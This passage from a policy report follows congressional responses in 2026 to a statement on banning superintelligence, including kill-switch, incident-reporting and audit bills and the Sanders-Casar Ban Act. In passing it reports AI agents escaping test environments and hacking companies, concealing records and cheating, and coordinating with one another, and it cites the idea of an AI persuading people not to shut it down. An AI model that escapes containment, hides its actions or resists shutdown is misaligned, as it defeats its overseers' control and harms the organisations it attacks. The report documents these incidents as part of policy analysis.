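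Members could cite the ban, but it didn't quickly lead to a law. Some Democrats preferred to wait until after the November elections, when they hoped to control the House. Elizabeth Warren said the chances of federal standards "would be high if it weren't for Donald Trump". Cruz, whose committee would have handled much of the legislation, said days after the ban that nobody had briefed him on the details.

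### Lieu and Moran

Ted Lieu did use the restrictions to argue for a bill. On 23 July he and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to a release from Lieu's office, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). The bill would also let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of a system that can cause catastrophic harm, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence.

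The bill would cover companies that generate at least $500 million a year, according to a news report on Rep. Ted Lieu's website. These companies would have to report serious incidents and, according to another report on the site, preserve records such as model weights for investigators. Lieu said the AI industry "has a gas pedal, but it doesn't have a brake pedal".

Nairametrics' *AI Kill Switch* (2026) called the bill a direct response to OpenAI's admission that its models had hacked Hugging Face. OpenAI made the admission on 21 July, two days before Lieu and Moran introduced the bill. They are unlikely to have written it and gathered endorsements that quickly, so the admission probably added urgency to a bill they were already working on. The June restrictions came early enough to have prompted the bill, and Lieu cited them too, saying the models' hacking abilities were so advanced that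 the Commerce Department had restricted access.

Lieu had signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk, which proposed no measures, so a compulsory kill switch is a new and much more specific demand. But it would not stop anyone from building superintelligence. Geoffrey Hinton had argued at Georgetown that a sufficiently persuasive AI would talk people out of switching it off. If he is right, a kill switch that works on the systems of 2026 may still fail on the superintelligent systems that the 2025 statement was about.

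Moran's change is more striking. At the June 2025 hearing he had asked about limits on China, but a year later he wanted legal duties for American companies. He introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act on 25 June 2026, a month before the kill switch bill. According to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*, developers would have to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Commerce Department within seven days of discovering them, and the department would have to tell Congress about the most serious threats within 48 hours. Reportable incidents would include attempts by a model to evade human oversight.

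Moran called the reporting bill an early-warning mechanism. In support of the kill switch, he said that AI will keep advancing, "and it should", and that stewardship means people keep the ability to control what they build. So his demands are new, but he still rejects the statement's central request to stop developing a particular kind of AI.

Moran does have a connection to a signatory, Mark Beall, who answered his question at that hearing. Beall's group, the AI Policy Network, endorsed the kill switch bill, according to a report on Lieu's website, and Beall may well have influenced Moran. But the two had talked months before the statement came out, so their relationship would probably have developed much the same way without it.

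### Beyer and the ten-member letter

In the spring of 2026, Don Beyer defended state AI laws by introducing the GUARDRAILS Act, which would repeal Trump's December order against them. Schatz introduced a matching bill in the Senate. In his office's release, *Beyer, Matsui, Lieu, Jacobs, McClain Delaney Introduce Legislation*, Beyer said that states must be able to protect the public until the federal government acts. His office also said he was studying part-time for a master's degree in machine learning, so he probably knew about AI's risks before the statement.

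When Trump set up voluntary vetting, Beyer objected that companies could still release powerful models "without undergoing meaningful evaluation or review". He called the approach "simply not sufficient" in his office's statement, *AI Caucus Co-Chair Beyer Response to Trump's Latest AI Executive Order*. This suggests he wanted compulsory evaluation before release. That would go beyond his own AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, which covers public reporting on subjects such as training data.

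In September Beyer helped lead the letter in which ten members urged House leaders to move quickly on AI. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Lawmakers Call for Swift Action on AI Safeguards* reports that the signers cited an outside review of the Hugging Face attack, which found that agents had explored ways to conceal records of their actions. The signers also noted that OpenAI did not learn of the attack for about a week. They concluded that Congress could not rely on "self-selected public reporting" by companies and said it "may not receive another warning shot", according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*.

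The letter pointed to dozens of bipartisan bills that committees had already approved. ExecutiveGov's *Bipartisan Lawmakers Press House Leaders on AI Risks* names four that the members wanted to advance:

- the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act
- the CREATE AI Act
- the Federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Act
- the Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act

Beyer's press releases end with a standard biography that lists the same four bills, so ExecutiveGov may have taken them from there rather than from the letter. None of the four would prohibit superintelligence, and the CREATE AI Act would support more AI research by making a shared national resource for researchers permanent.

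The letter had little chance of producing a quick vote. The House was about to leave until after the November elections, and Speaker Mike Johnson cancelled the last day of votes. He had just said on CNN that Congress was "obviously less qualified" than AI developers to understand the technology, as Common Dreams reported. Trump had called the fears a hoax that same week.

On 19 November 2026, Beyer, Moran and the California Democrat George Whitesides launched a House caucus on AI safety and innovation, which will endorse bills and brief members after AI incidents. In the Office of Rep. George Whitesides' *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI* (2026), Beyer said that recent cyberattacks and "growing warnings from leaders and researchers at the companies" showed the risks were real. In October 2025 he had instead credited the "leading thinkers"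 behind the statement.

Whitesides complained in the same announcement that people in Washington too often presented the choice as "doing nothing and banning AI altogether". Seven of the caucus's 26 founding members are Republicans, according to *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026). Membership is a weak indicator of a member's view of superintelligence. The founders include Greg Casar, who wants a ban, and Ritchie Torres, who in 2025 called for AI dominance on the model of the Manhattan Project.

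### Khanna, Krishnamoorthi and Tokuda

Khanna, a California Democrat, moved closest to the statement's position. In June 2025 he had asked whether some high-risk uses of AI should require outside checks. In September 2026 he called for a federal AI regulator similar to those for nuclear energy and aircraft. He then cosponsored the Sanders-Casar ban, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

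The law firm also cites news reports that Khanna plans a Human Control Over AI Act. It would prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems, until federal guardrails are in place. The statement's prohibition is also conditional, but lifting this one would depend on those guardrails, and it could apply well before superintelligence exists. Company employees who deployed unauthorised systems or disabled safeguards could face criminal penalties.

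Khanna's position is new, but his reason for going so far is less clear. He called for the regulator the week Coxon resigned, and the resignation may have influenced him. No public remark has surfaced in which he credits the statement.

Raja Krishnamoorthi was working on an AGI Safety Act in June 2025, but it may never have been introduced in the House. There is no known record of its introduction, and Crowell & Moring's November 2026 discussion of frontier AI bills doesn't mention it. It is unknown whether Krishnamoorthi still wants proof of safety before release or would now limit development as well.

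Jill Tokuda's current position on superintelligence is also unknown. Her letter of December 2025 against blocking state AI laws did not mention it.

### Cruz, Obernolte and Lummis

Cruz's priority at the start of 2026 was much the same as in 2025. He told Raw Story in the spring that overriding state AI laws was important to the president, and that he was looking for measures that would do the most good and could pass. He said AI offered "enormous productivity gains" but also "very real downside risks".

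By September he sounded more worried. "This is scary stuff," he said on the television programme *The View*, where he discussed a bill on catastrophic risks that he was preparing with John Thune, the Senate majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. The bill targets nuclear and biological threats that AI might enable. Klobuchar said it would require developers to test their models with government experts. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) cites a report, based on unnamed sources, that draft versions would make companies legally responsible for reducing their models' harms.

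The bill revises one that Thune and Klobuchar introduced in 2023, and Thune said in July 2026 that he had been working on it "for quite a while". Compulsory testing would still be a major new demand from Cruz, who had spent 2025 trying to stop states from regulating AI. Cruz had not become an ally of groups like FLI, though. He shared posts that questioned whether Coxon was coordinating with non-profits that warn about AI destroying civilisation.

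Jay Obernolte made the fullest case for a single federal framework. In a January 2026 opening statement published by the House Science Committee, he said the framework must keep the United States ahead in developing and deploying AI. He argued that economic growth, technological progress and national security depend on this lead, and that the Chinese Communist Party was trying to undermine it. He also worried about cyberattacks and the personal data people entrust to AI. To address the risks, he wanted to strengthen the federal centre that evaluates AI models and develops standards for them.

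On 4 June he and Trahan released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The 269-page text would block state laws on AI development for three years, according to Mollenkamp of CQ Roll Call. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) noted that the White House was sceptical of any strict requirements on companies. In July the two members turned one part of the draft into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would require large developers to publish transparency reports and undergo independent audits (Washington Examiner, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*).

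The FRONTIER Act would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". This is a surprisingly strong power for Obernolte to support, since it covers development as well as release. But a company could keep building until the Secretary found such a risk, while under the statement it could not build superintelligence until scientists agreed that it would be done safely. The difference would matter most if the danger became obvious only when it was too late to intervene.

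The bill builds on Obernolte's January proposals but goes further. A House task force he led with Lieu had recommended better AI evaluations in December 2024. The ten-member letter he signed in September cited the recent incidents as its reasons. By November, Trahan was rewriting the bill to override only state laws weaker than the federal one and to require audits of recursive self-improvement. Lau and colleagues report that Obernolte had not yet agreed to the changes.

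Cynthia Lummis had predicted this kind of difficulty in the spring, when she told Raw Story that even members who want a basic federal standard have to decide "what's the level?" She said the answer was neither easy nor widely agreed. In December, AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) still found no clear consensus on the core of a federal law or on whether it should override state laws. Lummis's position since the spring is unknown.

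### Positions before and after

The last column covers public mentions of the statement up to early December 2026. "None known" means that no mention has surfaced.

| Member | Position before 22 October 2025 | Latest known position | Reason given | Mention of the statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Josh Hawley (R) | Federal testing of advanced AI, with options for preventing superintelligence | A vote on the same bill, plus civil and criminal liability for AI agents | Hacking by AI agents; companies should pay for harm they cause | None known |
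| Richard Blumenthal (D) | Same testing bill as Hawley | A vote on the same bill | Hacking by AI agents; industry-led testing is not enough | None known |
| Chris Murphy (D) | Had written publicly about AI | Civil and criminal liability for AI agents | Unknown | None known |
| Don Beyer (D) | Public reporting by AI developers | Stronger oversight, security and transparency | Cyberattacks; warnings from company leaders and researchers | Credited its "leading thinkers" in 2025, without backing a ban |
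| Ted Lieu (D) | Signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk | Compulsory kill switches and federal shutdown powers | Rogue AI systems; the June restrictions | None known |
| Nathaniel Moran (R) | Feared self-improving AI in China; wanted government out of innovators' way | Incident reports and kill switches | Early warning; human control of technology | None known |
| Ro Khanna (D) | Asked about compulsory checks for high-risk uses | Supports the Ban Act; plans a conditional ban on self-improving AI | Unknown | None known |
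| Raja Krishnamoorthi (D) | No release of AI until it is safe; planned an AGI Safety Act | Unknown | Unknown | None known |
| Jill Tokuda (D) | Called superintelligence an existential threat; proposed no measure | Unknown | Unknown | None known |
| Ted Cruz (R) | Block state AI laws; light federal regulation | Working on a bill about catastrophic risks | Nuclear and biological threats; wants to keep AI's productivity gains | None known |
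| Jay Obernolte (R) | Better federal evaluation of AI | Independent audits, emergency powers and one federal framework | American leadership, competition with China and recent AI incidents | None known |
| Cynthia Lummis (R) | Interested in federal AI law; views on superintelligence unknown | A basic federal standard that overrides state laws (spring 2026) | AI is interstate commerce, though the right standard is hard to agree | None known |

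## Bernie Sanders and the 2026 bill to ban superintelligence

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Khanna cosponsored, is the closest Congress has come to meeting the statement's demand. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar announced the bill on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. It would permanently ban superintelligence, which goes further than the statement, and halt work on the most advanced AI systems until a new federal department had written rules for them.

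Sanders announced the bill more than ten months after FLI published the statement. His position changed in several steps during those months, and the reasons he gave had little to do with FLI.

### Sanders and Casar before the ban

On 28 December 2025, nearly six weeks after his event with Geoffrey Hinton, Sanders cited Hinton's warning on CNN. His remarks there were only slightly stronger than what he had told Gizmodo in July.

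On 25 March 2026, Sanders introduced a bill that would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passes a law that "safeguards the public from the dangers of artificial intelligence" (U.S. Senate, 2026). He announced it with Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, the New York Democrat. The bill went to the Commerce Committee, which Ted Cruz chaired.

Like the statement, this bill proposed a halt with a condition for lifting it, but it would have halted the construction of data centres rather than the development of superintelligence. A company could have kept training more powerful models in its existing data centres, while a hospital chain might have had to wait to build a new one for patient records. The bill's condition was also much clearer than the statement's, because it depended on whether Congress had passed a law.

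The press release for the March bill, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, is good evidence of what his staff had in mind. It cites FLI's 2023 letter and names Elon Musk, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell among the signatories. It then cites more recent remarks by the heads of three AI companies. Musk said in December that he would slow AI down if he could. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in January that he would support a pause if he knew other companies and countries were pausing too, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic said something similar in February.

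The staff cited a three-year-old letter that Bengio and Russell had signed, but not the Statement on Superintelligence, which both men had signed five months before the bill. The staff may not have known about the Statement, or they may have preferred the 2023 letter because it asked governments to "institute a moratorium" if companies would not pause, which suited a moratorium bill.

Musk's name may also have attracted Sanders, who likes to quote billionaires against their own industry. The bill's summary, *Section by Section* (2026), lists Musk first among the experts and industry leaders whose warnings it quotes, and puts his fortune at $826.6 billion. It quotes his prediction that AI and robots will replace all jobs, and Amodei's that AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. Jobs were prominent in Sanders's case against AI, as they had been in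 2025.

In April, Sanders held a panel with American and Chinese scientists, so he was already interested in cooperation with China before he wrote it into the Ban Act. In June he introduced a bill for a sovereign wealth fund, funded by a one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, an Associated Press report. That bill was about who should profit from AI. He also cited the 2023 letter again in a post that month, according to coverage of the post.

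Sanders demanded the ban in September, about six weeks after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Axios reported that he was renewing his earlier call for a pause on advanced AI and adding a permanent ban on superintelligence, which he described on X as "an artificial mind smarter than any human, capable of operating independently beyond our control". OpenAI released its Astra model the same day, and the company's president said it might be powerful enough to count as AGI. The release is unlikely to have caused the proposal, since Sanders could hardly have put it together in a few hours.

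Casar's record is shorter. He signed the letter defending state AI laws in November 2025, but he is not known to have called for a ban on superintelligence before September 2026. When he and Sanders announced the bill, he said advanced AI was "less regulated than the average food truck". In an interview excerpted in Grabien's *Dem Rep. Casar*, he complained of news "almost every few days" about models that had escaped human control or defied orders.

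### What the bill bans

The Ban Act defines superintelligence in two ways, and a system needs to meet only one of them. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the first definition covers a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. The second covers a system that can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. A system that is bad at poetry and law could therefore still be illegal if it is good enough at hacking and biology to meet the second definition.

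The first definition had been much broader three weeks earlier. Sanders and Casar's one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, went out with the announcement and covered AI that would "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", as well as AI that someone could easily modify to reach that level. In the 23 September release, reprinted by the Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, the AI must instead *exceed* human performance across *most* domains.

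These small changes greatly affect what the bill would ban. An assistant that wrote, translated and coded about as well as an ordinary professional would arguably have met the September 3 definition, since it would match people across a broad range of tasks. On that reading, the bill might have permanently banned products already on sale. Roll Call reports that when Casar introduced the bill, he said that he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs and that the bill would not pause all AI systems. The latter claim would have been difficult to defend under the earlier wording. The sponsors are not known to have explained the changes.

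Even the narrower definition sets a lower bar than the statement, which describes superintelligence as AI that significantly outperforms *all* humans on *essentially all* cognitive tasks. The bill could apply to a system that was somewhat better than people at six out of ten tasks. It also still leaves unclear which people to compare the system with.

The Ban Act's wording probably comes from the Hawley-Blumenthal testing bill of September 2025, or from a source that both bills used, rather than from FLI's definition. Like the Ban Act, the testing bill covers AI that could "match or exceed" human performance, refers to "most domains or tasks", and includes systems that someone could easily modify to reach that level. The Ban Act does omit the testing bill's requirements that the AI can work on its own for long periods and can potentially modify itself.

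Casar told reporters that the Ban Act would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", according to Roll Call. These include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions. Stan describes self-modification more mildly, as a warning sign to watch for. The two accounts are consistent if the government would first make a company remove the ability and would ban the system only if the company failed.

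Deception could be the most troublesome item on that list. OpenAI's agents had tried to hide their cheating during the July attack, so a strict regulator might find deception in existing models.

### The pause, the new department and the penalties

It is hard to tell during training whether a system will exceed humans in most domains. The bill avoids this difficulty by using a measurable threshold for its pause, which would apply to systems trained with 10<sup>25</sup> or more computing operations. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill also uses a computing threshold, set ten times higher.

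The pause would begin at once and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would also have to submit its plans before developing a system and get approval before releasing it to the public.

The new department would be part of the cabinet, so its head would answer to the president, who would have a lot of influence over how long the pause lasts. A president who disliked AI could prolong it by leaving posts empty, while one who shared Trump's views could shorten it by filling them quickly and approving minimal rules. An advisory board of AI experts would advise the department independently on the science, but the published descriptions of the board don't include any power to keep the pause in place.

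The Tom's Guide article *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that the department could order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or disable it. The department would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence built despite the ban.

The penalties are far heavier than the fines in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill. Certain company decision-makers, and individuals acting on their own, could go to prison for up to 20 years if they broke the law recklessly. The sponsors compare this with the existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) describes as forced dissolution and loss of their charter. They could also lose the intellectual property and other assets connected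 with a violation.

The bill would make it US policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence, coordinate with allies and use tools such as export controls. The new department would work with the State Department on the agreements. The ban and pause in the US would not depend on these efforts. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the tech industry, objected to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. Hassabis and Amodei had attached much the same condition to the remarks that Sanders's office quoted in March.

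### How the bill differs from the statement

The Ban Act would prohibit superintelligence, as the statement calls for, but it includes no condition for lifting the ban. Its separate pause on advanced AI does include such a condition, but covers many systems that the statement would not prohibit.

| | The statement | The bill's ban on superintelligence | The bill's pause on advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
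| What it stops | Development of AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks | Development and deployment of AI that exceeds human performance in most domains, or could destroy or disempower humanity | Development of systems trained with 10<sup>25</sup> or more operations |
| How long it lasts | Until scientists broadly agree that it will be done safely and controllably, and the public strongly supports it | Permanently | Until the new department is fully staffed and has set clear rules |
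| Who decides when it ends | Not stated | Congress, by passing another law | The new department, under the president |
| Role of public support | One of the two conditions for lifting the ban | None, apart from elections | None, apart from elections |
| Enforcement | Not stated | Prison, dissolution of companies, loss of assets, destruction of the system | The same penalties for violators; charters and approvals once the pause ends |
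| Other countries | No jurisdiction stated | International agreements and export controls | No separate measure known |

A "permanent" ban in a US statute can still be repealed, though Landes points out in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that Congress would have to act again to reverse it. Suppose that in 2040 nearly every AI researcher believed superintelligence could be built safely, and 90% of voters wanted it. A law based on the statement would let development begin once someone had certified both facts. Under the Ban Act, development would stay illegal until both chambers passed a repeal and the president signed it, or Congress overrode a veto.

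This difference weakens Dean Ball's objection to the "until proven safe" part of the statement, since Sanders and Casar oppose superintelligence permanently. Ball would still have reason to object to their proposal, because charters and approvals for advanced AI amount to the kind of licensing he had argued against.

The bill might also divide the statement's signatories. The permanent ban would presumably suit Johnnie Moore, while the pause is closer to the safety requirements Stuart Russell had in mind.

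### The grounds Sanders and Casar gave

*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the announcement from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, bases its argument mainly on events in the summer of 2026. It says OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all admitted that their AI had escaped human control and hacked other companies.

MeriTalk gives more detail on these cases. OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated test environment, attacked Hugging Face, and got into four other publicly available services. Anthropic reported that Claude models had reached the internet from test environments run by outside firms and broken into the real systems of three organisations. Meta's model got online through a mistake in a test's setup and then hacked another company.

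The release quotes messages that investigators found among OpenAI's agents, including "We should obey collective". It says that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach, but the ten House members who wrote to their leaders that month put it at about a week. It also says that people had recently used AI to create new viruses, and that AI could therefore help someone develop a biological weapon.

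The second argument uses the companies' own promises. Meta had said it would "stop development", and OpenAI had said it would "halt further development", if their systems became too dangerous to operate safely. Anthropic had made a similar commitment in 2023. Sanders's office says the bill "holds these frontier labs to their words". The argument supports the pause well, because the companies had promised to stop until they had adequate safeguards, but it is weaker support for a permanent ban, which none of the quoted promises mentions.

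Neither this release nor the one of 23 September mentions the Statement on Superintelligence. The later release quotes Sanders as saying, "Scientists have been clear: AI is an existential threat to humanity." He could have meant the statement's signatories, but scientists had also said this in 2023, and some had said it to him in person. Press coverage does not report any mention of the statement in the bill's findings, the opening section that gives the reasons for the bill.

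Current employees of AI companies also supported the bill. The Los Angeles Times names Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who does safety research at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking for himself. Neither is known to have signed the statement, though FLI's list includes some researchers from both companies. Scholz thought the current path would most likely end in an "existential catastrophe", and said a ban would be a positive change "for the foreseeable future". The latter phrase would fit a conditional prohibition at least as well as a permanent one.

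The hacking incidents explain the timing of the bill much better than the statement does. The sponsors spoke at FLI's Pro-Human Assembly eight days before they introduced the bill, but they had announced it twelve days before the Assembly, with most of its main provisions already in place. Hinton is a more plausible link than the Assembly, because Sanders had cited him before proposing either a halt to data centres or a ban. But Sanders heard Hinton's argument in November and did not announce a ban until the following September, after the incidents.

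### The response in Washington

AP said that the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress that had failed to agree even on milder AI rules. Khanna is the only cosponsor known by name, though there may be others. On the day the bill was introduced, he called for an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards", a much smaller step than a ban.

No Republican member is known to have supported the bill or responded to it directly, and AP's report quotes none. The report includes the argument about China that Speaker Mike Johnson had also made. Sanders answered it with the same comparison to Reagan's nuclear treaty that he had used at the Assembly.

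President Trump did not reply directly to the bill, but his views were clear. On 22 September, the day before Sanders and Casar introduced it, he told the UN General Assembly that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. "Whoever wins superintelligence wins," he said, and he claimed that America was far ahead of China. Casar responded in the release that Trump "says he wants to encourage it", which is a fair description of the speech, though the word "encourage" is Casar's.

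Trump also told the UN that he would call AI "superintelligence" from then on, because "artificial" made it sound fake. If his supporters adopt the term, a bill to ban superintelligence will sound to them like a bill to ban all AI. Sanders told AP that Trump had "very little understanding of what this issue is about" and was mainly worried about what a slowdown would do to the economy.

ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* reports that Trump intended to form an AI Force and appoint an AI czar to lead federal AI policy. These would give the government more people working on AI, but nothing in the article suggests they would have the power to stop a company from developing AI.

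Democrats mostly put forward other ideas instead of attacking the Ban Act. Governors Wes Moore of Maryland and Gavin Newsom of California, both possible presidential candidates for 2028, announced their own AI measures within about a week of the bill. In Congress, George Whitesides complained in November about talk of banning AI altogether. He did not name Sanders, but his remark suggests that some Democrats wanted to avoid being associated with anything called a ban.

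### The elections and the December speech

Sanders wanted superintelligence to be an election issue. "Candidates have got to start talking about it now," he said on the day he introduced the bill (Wu, 2026, *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*).

After Democrats won both chambers in November, Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, posted three demands on X: pause advanced AI, regulate the industry and permanently ban superintelligence. These are the main aims of the Ban Act. She is at least the fourth member of Congress to support a ban, after Sanders, Casar and Khanna. She is not known to have credited the statement for her position.

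The results are weak evidence that voters wanted a ban on superintelligence. Landes reports that about 45 local measures on data centres were on the ballot, and that about 33 restrictive ones passed. But the campaigns were mostly about electricity bills, noise and pressure on local infrastructure. Those results support Sanders's March bill on data centres more than his September bill, and someone who voted against a nearby data centre may have no opinion on superintelligence.

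Sanders read the elections more optimistically. In a Senate floor speech on 2 December, he called AI a "national emergency" and said that voters "in every part of this country" had responded well to policies against its advance, according to *Call Me A Radical* (Phillips 2026). He again asked for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence.

Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026) reports that he pointed to recent disruptions to air travel, banking and email, and to cyberattacks involving AI, and said these could be the start of "catastrophic breakdowns". It is unclear whether AI caused the disruptions. He also compared AI with unsafe toys and with restaurants that make their customers sick, which the authorities would quickly shut down. As in September, he relied on warnings from AI's creators and leading researchers. Neither account of the speech mentions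 the Statement on Superintelligence.

Sanders could draw on what AI companies had said that week. Amodei wrote on 30 November that Anthropic would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, and would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model in research to improve later ones. Common Dreams overstated this as a halt to development of Anthropic's most advanced models. Amodei also called for a legal limit on how fast AI can build itself, an idea that others in the industry attacked.

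On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called for "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. They wrote that progress past each new level of capability should require proof of sufficient safeguards. Their proposal is closer to the statement than the Ban Act is in one respect, because it makes further development depend on evidence of safety. But they were describing how to build superintelligence in steps, and their proposal does not require broad scientific consensus or strong public support first.

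The next day, Amazon released Ergo, a large AI model that anyone can download and run on their own computers. The bill's new department could order a company to disable a system in its own data centre, but it could not easily recover downloaded copies of a model like Ergo.

The Senate bill, S. 5493, and the House bill, H.R. 10538, were still in committee when Sanders gave his speech, and they will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027. He plans to reintroduce the legislation in the new Congress. Democratic leaders will then control the committees and the timetable in both chambers, so a hearing is much more likely than it was under Cruz. Passing the bill would be far harder, because it would normally need 60 votes in the Senate and then either Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each chamber to override his veto.
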